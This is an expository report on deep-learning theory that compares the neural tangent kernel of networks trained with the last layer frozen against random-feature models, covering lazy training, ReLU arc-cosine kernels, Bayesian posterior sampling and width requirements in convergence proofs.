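# Neural tangent kernels with the last layer frozen, compared with random-feature models

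## Wide networks, kernels and the choice of which layers to train

The width of a neural network is the number of neurons in its hidden layers. Gradient descent can train a very wide network with random initial weights to nearly the same function that a kernel method would find. Kernel methods are an older family of techniques that predict the value at a new input by comparing that input with the training examples, and their theory is far more complete than that of neural networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved this correspondence in *Neural Tangent Kernel* for fully connected networks of any depth, in the limit of infinite width.

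The kernel method that a wide network matches depends on which layers gradient descent trains. Training only the last layer, with the hidden layers kept at their random initial values, gives a random-feature model. Freezing the last layer and training all the layers below it gives a different kernel, built from the gradients of the network's output with respect to the hidden-layer weights. Training every layer gives the sum of the two kernels. In the infinite-width limit, all three kernels are fixed before training begins, so comparing them means comparing fixed sets of features, even when the hidden weights are trained.

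### A two-layer network and its linearisation

The simplest network in which the choice arises has one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x), with r running from 1 to m.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Neuron r takes the inner product of x with its weight vector wᵣ and passes the result through an activation function σ. In this literature, σ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(z, 0), so a neuron outputs zero unless wᵣ·x is positive. The last layer multiplies each neuron's output by a number aᵣ and adds the results.

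Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, analysed exactly this network. They drew each wᵣ from a standard Gaussian distribution, set each aᵣ to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and measured the fit to n training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) by the squared loss

L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly moving the weights a small step against the gradient of L. Proofs often use the limit where the step size goes to zero, which turns the updates into a differential equation called gradient flow.

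The factor 1/√m matters more than it may seem to. A sum of m terms with random signs has a typical size of √m, so the factor keeps the initial output at a moderate size however wide the network is. It also makes the output insensitive to any one neuron. Training has to change the output by a moderate amount, and m neurons can achieve this together while each moves very little. In a wide network, then, the weights finish close to where they started, and a first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights describes the network well. Writing aᵣ and wᵣ for the initial values, and Δaᵣ and Δwᵣ for the changes during training, the expansion is

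f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (1/√m) Σᵣ Δaᵣ σ(wᵣ·x) + (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ′(wᵣ·x) (Δwᵣ·x),

where f₀ is the network before training and σ′ is the slope of the activation, which for ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. This is the linearised network. It is still a nonlinear function of x, but it is linear in the changes Δaᵣ and Δwᵣ, and those are what training determines.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the case where a network stays close to its linearisation throughout training "lazy training". They attribute it to the scale of the output rather than to width itself. If a factor α(m) replaces 1/√m, a wide network with smooth neurons whose initial outputs average to zero becomes lazy whenever m·α(m) grows without bound. This condition holds for 1/√m but not for 1/m, which leads to the mean-field limit, where the training dynamics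 do not reduce to those of a linear model even at infinite width. The kernel description therefore depends on the normalisation and does not hold for wide networks in general.

### Kernels, kernel regression and the norm of a function

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. One way to build one is to choose a feature map φ, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and to set k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Every valid kernel arises in this way, although the list may have to be infinitely long. Kernel regression needs only the scores. It collects the similarities between all pairs of training inputs in an n × n matrix K, the Gram matrix, and predicts

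f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with c = K⁻¹y,

where y is the vector of training labels. A training example therefore influences the prediction at x in proportion to its similarity to x, and the coefficients c make the function pass through every label exactly. (If K has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. Adding a small multiple of the identity to K gives kernel ridge regression, which no longer fits the labels exactly.)

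Each kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains every function of the form f(x) = b·φ(x) whose weight vector b has finite length, and the norm of f is the length of the shortest b that produces it. For φ(x) = (x₁, 0.1x₂), the function f(x) = x₁ needs the weights (1, 0) and has norm 1, while f(x) = x₂ needs the weights (0, 10) and has norm 10. Moving the 0.1 to the first coordinate gives a kernel with the same space of functions but swaps the two norms. On a sphere, the random-feature kernel and the tangent kernels differ in a similar way, in the norms they give to the spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's equivalent of waves of increasing frequency.

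### Why gradient descent finds the smallest solution

An overparameterised model has more weights than training examples, so many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and have the same loss. Gradient descent ends at one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this selection with the equation b₁ + 2b₂ = 1, which represents regression on one training example with features (1, 2) and label 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, ½) and infinitely many others fit this example.

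The gradient of the squared loss here is (b₁ + 2b₂ − 1) times the vector (1, 2), so every step is parallel to (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights move along the line through the origin in that direction and stop where it meets the set of solutions, at (1/5, 2/5). This is the shortest solution, with a squared length of 1/5, compared with 1/4 for (0, ½) and 1 for (1, 0). If the weights had started at (0, 1), they would have reached (−1/5, 3/5), the solution nearest to that starting point.

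In the general case, the feature vectors of the n training examples form the rows of a matrix Φ. Every gradient is a linear combination of these rows, so weights that start at zero remain a linear combination of them. Any other exact solution differs from the one gradient descent reaches by a vector perpendicular to all the rows, and by Pythagoras' theorem, adding that vector increases the norm of the weights. Gradient descent therefore reaches the minimum-norm interpolant, b = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y.

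The matrix ΦΦᵀ in this formula is the Gram matrix K, and substituting b into b·φ(x) gives the kernel regression formula. In the two-weight example, K is the single number 1² + 2² = 5. A new input with features (1, 0) has similarity 1 to the training example, so kernel regression predicts 1 × (1/5) × 1 = 1/5, which equals the weight b₁ that gradient descent found. Gradient descent from zero on a linear model therefore gives the same function as kernel regression, the one with the smallest norm among all functions in the RKHS that fit the data. Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021), in *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models*, use this closed form for a linearised network in which only the hidden layer trains, and prove that gradient descent on that model converges to this solution.

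A randomly initialised network already computes a function f₀, so the linearised network fits the residuals yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ) and ends at the solution closest to its initial weights. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) neglects f₀ because initialisations close to the standard ones can make it vanish. One way is to create the neurons in pairs with equal wᵣ and opposite aᵣ, so that the outputs of each pair cancel. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) uses a symmetric initialisation of this type and notes that the limiting kernel stays the same.

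### Three ways to train the network

When only the last layer is trained, the changes Δwᵣ are zero and the features are the neuron outputs σ(wᵣ·x). The network is then exactly linear in its m trainable weights at any width, so *To Grok Grokking* (2026) treats it as a special case of linear regression. As m grows, the kernel for two inputs approaches the product of a neuron's outputs on those inputs, averaged over random neurons.

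When only the hidden layer is trained, the Δaᵣ are zero and the features are the gradients aᵣσ′(wᵣ·x)x. The network is nonlinear in its md trainable weights, so the kernel description holds only to the extent that training is lazy. For ReLU, the limiting kernel is the inner product of the two inputs times the probability that a random neuron is active on both.

Training both layers of a two-layer network adds the gradient features of the hidden weights to the random features σ(wᵣ·x), as *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) describes. This gives m(d + 1) features in all, and if both layers have the same learning rate, the kernel is the sum of the kernels from the two sets. If the hidden weights learn s times as fast as the last layer, their kernel is multiplied by s in the sum, because the ratio of the learning rates changes the norm that gradient flow minimises,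 as Misiakiewicz and Montanari's calculation shows.

With d = 100 inputs and m = 10,000 neurons, the hidden layer has a million weights and the last layer has 10,000. Misiakiewicz and Montanari remark that fitting both layers gives nearly the same result as fitting the hidden layer alone, and they study the hidden layer alone in place of both. This is plausible when d is large, but less so when d is 2 or 3, because the last layer then has a third or a quarter of all the weights.

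The kernel of a deeper network splits in the same way. Jacot and colleagues compute it layer by layer, and at each depth their formula has one term for learning in the last layer and another for learning in all the layers below.

### One name for two kernels

Researchers define the neural tangent kernel differently. Jacot and colleagues, who introduced the term, sum over every parameter of the network, including those in the last layer. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, use "NT" for the hidden-layer part and "RF" for the last-layer part. They note in a footnote that "neural tangent" often means the two together, but that separate names are more convenient, especially since the last-layer part has a much smaller dimension. Ju and colleagues also fix the top-layer weights and call what remains the NTK model.

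The term "random features" is also ambiguous. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) uses it in the common sense, for a network with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. Chizat and colleagues describe the whole linearised two-layer network as a random feature model, which is also correct because gradients at random weights are random features of the input.

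Comparisons of "NTK" with random features can mislead because the term has two meanings. Such a comparison is between one part of the network and the other in Ju and colleagues' usage, but between a sum and one of its terms in Jacot and colleagues' usage. The table below gives separate terms for the two cases.

| Layers in training | Trainable weights (two-layer network) | Term for the infinite-width kernel | Other names in use |
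|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | m | random-feature kernel | conjugate kernel, NNGP kernel |
| All except the last | md | hidden-layer tangent kernel | NT (Ghorbani and colleagues), NTK (Ju and colleagues) |
| All layers | m(d + 1) | full tangent kernel | neural tangent kernel, NTK (Jacot and colleagues) |

Before training, an infinitely wide network with random weights is a draw from a Gaussian process, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). The covariance of this process is the random-feature kernel, apart from any contribution from an output bias. In this report, a *random-feature model* means a finite-width network with its hidden layers frozen.

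### Why theorists freeze the last layer

Researchers freeze the last layer mostly for proofs and comparisons. One reason is that the full tangent kernel is the sum of the random-feature kernel and a kernel from training the hidden layers. If the full kernel does better than the random-feature kernel, that doesn't show how well training the hidden layers works on its own. Freezing the last layer removes the random-feature term and leaves only the hidden-layer kernel.

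Freezing the last layer also shortens convergence proofs. Du and colleagues track the network's predictions on the training set, which change at a rate that depends on a Gram matrix, and this matrix changes as the weights move. When the aᵣ are frozen at ±1, their squares equal 1, so for fixed training inputs the matrix depends only on which neurons are active on which examples. If every wᵣ stays close to its starting point, few neurons switch on or off, the matrix barely changes, and the training error shrinks exponentially. This fast decrease keeps the total movement of the weights small, as the argument requires. If the aᵣ were trained too, the proof would also have to control their movement and a second term in the matrix. Du and colleagues extend the technique to joint training after proving the simpler case.

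Training only the last layer would have been simpler still, because that problem is convex and a wide enough network can fit the data. Du and colleagues mention this alternative and add that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in both cases but learns different functions.

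## Training only the last layer: the random-feature model

The kernel of the random-feature model is more than twenty years older than the neural tangent kernel. In *Priors for Infinite Networks*, Neal (1994) studied Bayesian neural networks, which start from a prior distribution over the weights. This prior has little direct meaning and matters mainly because it implies a prior over functions. Neal showed that, with suitably scaled weights, the prior over functions approaches a sensible limit as the number of hidden neurons grows, so a network doesn't have to be small to avoid overfitting. If the last-layer weights are Gaussian, the limit is a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. This follows from the central limit theorem, because the output is a sum of many small independent terms, one per neuron.

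A Gaussian process needs a covariance function, which gives the covariance between a random function's values at any two inputs. Neal didn't provide one in his proof. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, calculated it for certain activations and weight priors, which made it possible to predict with an infinitely wide network in time proportional to n³ for n training examples.

### Random features as a cheap kernel method

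In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht started with a known kernel that was too slow to use on large datasets. The Gram matrix for n training examples has n² entries, and training a support vector machine (a kernel classifier) on half a million examples could take days on a powerful workstation. They proposed replacing the kernel with a short list of random features z(x), chosen so that z(x)·z(x′) ≈ k(x, x′), and fitting an ordinary linear model to those features.

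Their main construction covers kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′, such as the Gaussian kernel. It draws m random directions ω from the kernel's Fourier transform and computes cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each. For one direction, the inner product of these two features at x and x′ is cos(ω·(x − x′)), whose average over ω is k(x, x′). The average over m directions is off by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). For a given pair of inputs, about 1,060 directions are enough for an error below 0.1 with 99% probability, whatever the input dimension d. Guaranteeing an error below ε for all pairs in a bounded region at once takes a number of directions that grows roughly as d/ε².

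On a census data set with 32,000 training examples, 500 random directions gave a test error of 14.9% in 9 seconds, compared with 15.1% in 7 minutes for an exact support vector machine. The approximation did worse on a forest-cover data set with 522,000 examples, where the Fourier features had an error of 11.6% even with 5,000 directions. The exact method had an error of 2.2% but took 44 hours. A second kind of random feature, based on random grids, matched the 2.2% in 25 minutes. Rahimi and Recht attribute the gap to the task, in which memorising local detail helps more than smooth interpolation.

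As a neural network, the Fourier version has a frozen hidden layer of cosine and sine neurons and a trained last layer. Replacing these activations with ReLU gives the random-feature model of a standard network, but the kernel now follows from the chosen activation.

### A convex problem at any width

With the hidden weights fixed, the two-layer network is f(x) = a·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the m numbers σ(wᵣ·x)/√m. The squared loss is ½‖Φa − y‖², where the rows of Φ are the feature vectors of the training examples. The loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to a is ΦᵀΦ, which does not depend on a and has no negative eigenvalues. The loss is therefore convex, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges to a global minimum for any number of neurons m.

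Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, note that a network with only its last layer trained is identical to its linearisation. The trained weights can therefore move as far as they need to fit the data, and lazy training is not required.

Width still affects the minimum. With fewer neurons than training examples, the model generally cannot fit arbitrary labels. At any finite width, its kernel is a random approximation to the infinite-width kernel.

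### The limiting kernel for ReLU

The kernel of the finite model is the inner product of two feature vectors,

φ(x)·φ(x′) = (1/m) Σᵣ σ(wᵣ·x) σ(wᵣ·x′).

This is an average of m independent terms with the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers it approaches

k(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)],

where w is a standard Gaussian vector. Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), evaluated this expectation for ReLU and a family of related activations.

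For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, only the part of w in the plane of the two inputs matters. In polar coordinates, this part has a length r and a direction ψ measured from x, so that w·x = r cos ψ and w·x′ = r cos(ψ − θ). The neuron is active on both inputs when ψ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2. The direction is uniform and independent of r, and r² has mean 2, which gives

k(x, x′) = 2 · (1/2π) ∫ cos ψ cos(ψ − θ) dψ = (1/2π) [(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ],

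with the integral taken over that range. Writing u = x·x′ = cos θ and doubling the result gives Cho and Saul's arc-cosine kernel of degree 1,

κ₁(u) = (1/π) (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)).

The doubling comes from normalisation. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, scale the network by √(2/m) instead of 1/√m, so that κ₁(1) = 1. For inputs that don't have unit length, the kernel is the product of their lengths times κ₁ of the cosine of the angle between them.

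For opposite inputs, κ₁(−1) = 0, because no ReLU neuron without a bias is active on both. For perpendicular inputs, κ₁(0) = 1/π ≈ 0.32, which is positive because ReLU outputs are never negative and a quarter of the neurons are active on both. The eigenvalues of κ₁ fall as a power of the frequency and determine which functions have a small norm.

### Deeper networks

In a deeper random-feature model, suppose the inputs have length 1 and each hidden layer has the √2 normalisation. The outputs of a wide first hidden layer then again have a length close to 1, and their inner product is close to κ₁(u). A neuron in the second hidden layer applies random Gaussian weights to these outputs, so the calculation above repeats with κ₁(u) in place of u. For a network with L layers of weights (L is not the loss here), the limiting kernel is κ₁ applied L − 1 times:

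κ₁(κ₁(…κ₁(u)…)).

Two perpendicular inputs have similarity 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Adding layers therefore makes different inputs more similar by the time they reach the last layer. Without the √2, each layer would halve the squared length of its input.

Cho and Saul used such composed kernels in support vector machines. One task was to decide whether a white region in a small image was convex. The error ranged from 17.15% to 20.51%, depending on the activation and the number of compositions, compared with 19.13% for a Gaussian kernel and 18.63% for a deep belief net, a type of deep network common at the time. Several compositions often did better than one, but only when the higher layers used the degree-1 kernel. They had no formal explanation but suspected the reason was that this kernel preserves the lengths of its inputs.

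Each feature in a two-layer network has its own weight vector and shares nothing with the others. The features in the last hidden layer of a deeper network all depend on the same random weights below them, so they are correlated, as Bietti and Bach point out. If the first hidden layer has 100 neurons and the second has a million, averaging over the million features gives an accurate kernel value for that particular 100-neuron layer, but this value may be far from the limit. The composed formula therefore requires all the hidden layers to be wide.

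### Gradient descent as Bayesian inference

The random-feature kernel was first a covariance function, and it keeps that meaning when the last layer trains. Take a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance k as the prior, and condition it on the training labels. Let kₓ be the vector of similarities between a new input x and the training inputs. The posterior distribution of the function's value at x then has

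mean kₓᵀK⁻¹y and variance k(x, x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ.

The mean is the kernel regression formula. Lee and colleagues solve gradient flow for the last layer and find that the trained network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + kₓᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀(X) lists the initial outputs on the training inputs. Averaged over random initialisations, f₀ is zero and what remains is the posterior mean. A single run also contains the random term f₀(x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹f₀(X), which is the error made in predicting f₀(x) from its values at the training inputs. Because f₀ is itself a draw from the prior, the variance of this error is exactly the posterior variance. A single trained network is therefore one sample from the posterior, and the average of many independently initialised networks approaches the posterior mean. With the symmetric initialisation that makes f₀ vanish, a single run gives the mean directly but carries no information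 about the uncertainty.

This result assumes squared loss, labels without noise, an invertible matrix K, Gaussian initial weights in the last layer and training until convergence. It needs infinite width only to make k the fixed limiting kernel. For given hidden weights, a finite network with an invertible Gram matrix already samples the posterior for its own random kernel. For noisy labels, *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) uses a version of the argument with a regularised loss. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) suggests training an ensemble of networks in this way as a practical way to approximate exact Bayesian inference.

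The argument fails when all layers train, because it then involves two different kernels. The covariance of the initial function f₀ is still the random-feature kernel, but training corrects f₀ with the full tangent kernel. For example, a ReLU network might have one training input with label 1 and a new input at an angle of 60° to it (u = ½). The random-feature kernel between the two inputs is 0.61. Training only the last layer gives a mean prediction of 0.61 with variance 0.63, matching the posterior. The full tangent kernel is 0.94 between the inputs and 2 between an input and itself. Training every layer gives a mean of 0.94/2 = 0.47, which is the posterior mean for a prior with the full tangent kernel. However, that posterior has variance 1.56, while the trained networks have variance 0.65.

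Lee and colleagues conclude that full training does not sample the posterior of any probabilistic model, except possibly when the two kernels are proportional, as in a linear network without biases. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) explain that training the hidden layers adds their tangent kernel to the full one, but the initial function has no matching variance. They therefore add a fixed random function, with the hidden-layer tangent kernel as its covariance, to each network before training. In the infinite-width limit, a fully trained network then gives a posterior sample for the full tangent kernel. Training only the last layer needs no such addition, but, as He and colleagues note, it restricts the hidden layers to extracting random features.

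### The error of a finite width

At finite width m, the kernel is a sample average whose error shrinks as 1/√m. For a two-layer ReLU network with the √2 normalisation, the similarity of a unit-length input to itself has mean 1 and standard deviation √(5/m) over random draws of the weights. The standard deviation is 0.22 with 100 neurons and 0.022 with 10,000.

Regression uses the whole Gram matrix, so it is affected by the combined error across all entries. For bounded features, *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) bounds the expected largest singular value of the error matrix. To keep this error small relative to the size of K, the number of features must grow with the intrinsic dimension of K, which is its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue, times log n. A Gram matrix with a few dominant eigenvalues can therefore be approximated with far fewer features than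 there are training examples.

Good predictions may need fewer features than an accurate kernel matrix does. An early bound by Rahimi and Recht, restated in *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (2017), puts the excess test error at order 1/√n + 1/√m for n examples and m features. By this bound, matching the exact kernel method could take about as many features as examples. *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (2016) improves on this for ridge regression, showing that about √n log n features are enough for an error of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 14,000 features for a million examples.

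These bounds limit the damage from a finite width but do not give the average error. Putting the average kernel into the regression formula does not give the average error either, because the prediction depends on the inverse of K + γI, where γ is the strength of the regularisation. If K were a single number, either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and γ were 0.1, the average of 1/(K + γ) would be 1.15, but using the average K of 1 would give 0.91.

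Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, calculates the leading correction for ridge regression on a fixed training set. It is of order 1/m, with a remainder of order m^(−3/2), and depends on the covariances between entries of the random kernel. The correction to the training error depends only on the covariances among the training-set entries. The correction to the test error also depends on the covariances between those entries and the ones that link training and test inputs. Kim proves that no formula for the test correction can omit these additional covariances by constructing two models whose features agree on every training input but differ at one other point, and showing that the models have the same training correction but different test corrections.

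Kim tested the formulas on one-dimensional problems with 32 training examples and widths from 256 to 2,048, averaging over 6,000 random draws of the features. At γ = 0.1, the correction reduced the discrepancy from the average-kernel prediction at least tenfold in all 126 comparisons. Leaving out the covariances between training and test entries moved the predicted test error in the wrong direction for all three test distributions.

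The accuracy of the correction depends on the size of (G + γI)⁻¹Δ, where G is the average Gram matrix and Δ is the deviation of a particular draw from it. When γ is small, the inverse amplifies deviations along eigenvectors of G with small eigenvalues, and the approximation can fail even in a fairly wide network. Kim's results hold for a fixed positive γ, so they do not cover exact fits without regularisation. In those fits, the test error can peak when the number of neurons is close to the number of examples (double descent).

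## Training every layer except the last: the hidden-layer tangent kernel

Training the hidden layer with the last layer frozen is a nonlinear problem, so the network matches a kernel method only while training stays lazy. The kernel is as easy to compute as the random-feature kernel, but it is harder to show that gradient descent on the actual network follows it.

### The features and their kernel

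Setting every Δaᵣ to zero in the linearised two-layer network leaves

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ′(wᵣ·x) (x·Δwᵣ).

Neuron r supplies d features, the entries of the vector aᵣσ′(wᵣ·x)x/√m. For ReLU, this vector is a multiple of the input when the neuron is active and zero otherwise. In the random-feature model, the same neuron supplies only one feature, its output.

The inner product of the feature vectors of two inputs is

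(1/m) Σᵣ aᵣ² σ′(wᵣ·x) σ′(wᵣ·x′) (x·x′).

If the output weights aᵣ are +1 or −1, their squares equal 1, and as m grows the inner product approaches

(x·x′) E[σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)].

For ReLU, the product of the two slopes is 1 when the neuron is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the probability of joint activity. For inputs at an angle θ, the derivation of κ₁ already gave the range of directions in which this happens, an arc of length π − θ, so the probability is (π − θ)/2π. With inputs of length 1 and the √(2/m) normalisation, which doubles the kernel, the result is

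u κ₀(u), where κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π.

The function κ₀ is Cho and Saul's arc-cosine kernel of degree 0. Du and colleagues keep the factor 1/√m, so their kernel is half as large.

The minimum-norm solution shows which weights move. Gradient descent on the linearised network ends at

Δwᵣ = (aᵣ/√m) Σᵢ cᵢ σ′(wᵣ·xᵢ) xᵢ, with c = K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where K is the Gram matrix of these features. Each neuron moves only along the training inputs on which it was active at the start. A neuron that was inactive on all of them never moves.

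Ju and colleagues simplify the features further by treating the product aᵣΔwᵣ as the trainable quantity, which removes aᵣ from the formula. This changes nothing when all the output weights have the same size. When their sizes differ, it changes which solution has the smallest norm at finite width. In the infinite-width limit, it only rescales the kernel, because aᵣ and wᵣ are independent.

### Values of the two kernels

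The table compares the kernels of a two-layer ReLU network for inputs of length 1, with the √(2/m) normalisation, output weights whose mean square is 1, and equal learning rates in both layers.

| u = x·x′ | Angle | Hidden-layer tangent kernel, uκ₀ | Random-feature kernel, κ₁ | Full tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.945 | 0.990 | 1.936 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.333 | 0.609 | 0.942 |
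| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| −0.5 | 120° | −0.167 | 0.109 | −0.058 |

The two kernels differ by one term:

κ₁(u) = uκ₀(u) + √(1 − u²)/π.

This term is positive except at u = 1 and u = −1, so the random-feature kernel assigns a higher similarity to every pair of inputs except identical or opposite ones. The hidden-layer tangent kernel is zero for perpendicular inputs, so a single training example has no influence on predictions for inputs at right angles to it. Beyond 90° the kernel is negative, so raising the output at one input lowers it at the other, which cannot happen with the random-feature kernel.

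The kernels also behave differently for nearly identical inputs. At a small angle θ (in radians), the hidden-layer tangent kernel uκ₀ is approximately 1 − θ/π, and the random-feature kernel κ₁ is approximately 1 − θ²/2. At 8°, the first has fallen by about 5% and the second by about 1%. The difference comes from neurons whose activation boundary lies between the two inputs, which make up a fraction θ/π of all neurons. When the input crosses such a boundary, the neuron's output changes continuously, but its gradient feature jumps between zero and a full copy of the input.

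*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) describes this as a difference in smoothness. For the random-feature kernel, the distance between two feature vectors is never larger than the distance between the inputs. For the full tangent kernel, no constant multiple of the input distance bounds the feature distance, because the hidden-layer gradient features can differ by an amount proportional to the square root of the input distance. For the pair at 8°, the inputs are 0.141 apart, their random features are 0.139 apart, and their hidden-layer gradient features are 0.33 apart.

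At finite width, the linearised ReLU network has small jumps, although the network it approximates is continuous. Bietti and Mairal point out that finite networks and their linearisations compute functions outside the RKHS of the limiting kernel, so these functions may lack the smoothness that the limit guarantees.

### How small weight changes add up

Counting powers of m explains why the weights hardly move while the output changes by an amount of order one. The gradient of the loss for one neuron is

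∂L/∂wᵣ = (1/√m) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) aᵣ σ′(wᵣ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

For a fixed training set, the factor 1/√m limits the movement of wᵣ to about 1/√m. The neuron's contribution to the output is also scaled by 1/√m, so it changes by about 1/m. The output weight aᵣ appears in both the gradient and the output, so this change is proportional to aᵣ², which is positive. Changes driven by the same error therefore have the same sign across neurons, and m of them add up to order one. If the neurons moved equally far but the changes had random signs, the total would be only about 1/√m.

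Suppose a network has d = 100 inputs, m = 10,000 neurons, output weights aᵣ = ±1, the 1/√m factor, and an initial output of zero. It is trained on a single example of length 1 with label 1, on which about 5,000 neurons are active. The minimum-norm solution moves each active neuron's weight vector wᵣ, which typically has length 10, by 0.02 along the input if aᵣ = 1 and against it if aᵣ = −1. Each of these neurons then adds 0.0002 to the output, for a total of 1. If the signs of their contributions were random, the total would typically be only about 0.014 in magnitude.

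In the same example, the linearised network outputs 1, but the actual network with the same weight changes outputs 0.996. The active neurons with aᵣ = −1 move against the input, and about 40 of them start so close to their boundary that they switch off. These neurons contribute less to the output than the linearisation predicts. In general, the number of neurons that switch grows as √m and each one causes an error of order 1/m, so the total error shrinks as 1/√m. For smooth activations, the second-order Taylor terms give an error of at most this order.

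Jacot and colleagues find the same effect in deep networks. The change in each hidden activation vanishes as the width grows, which they call somewhat counterintuitive because researchers usually assume that training gives the hidden layers good representations. Together, the many small changes still have a significant effect on the output. The lecture notes *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argue that these changes do not amount to feature learning, because the hidden representations stay close to their initial values.

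Jacot and colleagues also measured the tangent kernel of networks with four layers of weights, all trained, before and after 200 steps of gradient descent. The kernel grew noticeably at a width of 500 and stayed almost fixed at a width of 10,000.

### A convergence proof with the last layer frozen

Power counting assumes a fixed training set and doesn't show how wide the network must be. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent drives the training error of a finite ReLU network to zero, assuming inputs of length 1 and bounded labels. Their proof covers unlimited training time, whereas Jacot and colleagues' theorem that the kernel stays constant covers smooth activations at infinite width over a finite training time.

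The proof follows the vector p(t) of predictions on the n training inputs. Under gradient flow,

dp/dt = H(t)(y − p(t)),

where the entry Hᵢⱼ(t) is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs at time t. If H were constant, the part of the error along each of its eigenvectors would shrink exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. A zero eigenvalue would leave part of the error in place forever. Two copies of the same input would cause this, because they give H two identical rows. Du and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width matrix, λ₀, is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel.

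A fast decrease of the error and a small movement of the weights depend on each other. The proof resolves this circularity in four steps.

1. At initialisation, a width of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ) makes the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) at least ¾λ₀, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Suppose that no weight vector moves further than a radius R. A neuron can then switch on or off for input xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ started between −R and R. Since wᵣ·xᵢ is a standard Gaussian number, the probability of this is at most about 0.8R. Adding up the possible changes over all n² entries of H shows that a radius of order δλ₀/n² keeps the smallest eigenvalue above λ₀/2.
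3. While the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the squared training error falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t). Each weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) times the remaining error. Integrating this speed over time limits its total movement to the order of √n‖y − p(0)‖/(√m λ₀).
4. A large enough m makes this movement smaller than R. If a weight vector ever left the radius, there would be a first moment when it did. All the bounds hold up to that moment, and they place the vector strictly inside the radius, which is a contradiction.

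The last step requires m to be of order n⁵‖y − p(0)‖²/(λ₀⁴δ²). The initial squared error is at most of order n/δ, which gives the final condition, a width of order

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

For 1,000 training examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, and the other factors make the requirement larger because λ₀ is at most ½. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities and expected that better ones would reduce the required width. This width does not depend on the final training error, whereas an earlier proof by Li and Liang required more neurons for a lower error.

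Du and colleagues also trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, switched a smaller share of their activations on or off, and stayed closer to their initial weights. These results agree with the proof, but neither the theorem nor the experiment concerns test error, and random labels have no pattern that could generalise.

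The same width is enough for gradient descent with finite steps if the step size η is at most of order λ₀/n². Each step then multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. When both layers train, the required width grows only by a logarithmic factor and the guaranteed rate stays the same. Training the last layer adds a second Gram matrix with no negative eigenvalues, which cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of the sum.

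### When the linearisation fails

Chizat and colleagues give a general test for squared loss. Let Df be the derivative of the model's output with respect to its weights, and D²f the second derivative. Training is lazy if

‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1

at initialisation. The condition compares two relative changes during a small gradient step: the decrease in the loss and the change in the gradient features. If the loss falls much faster than the features change, the model can fit the data before its features have changed noticeably. The condition is sufficient, but training can also be lazy without it.

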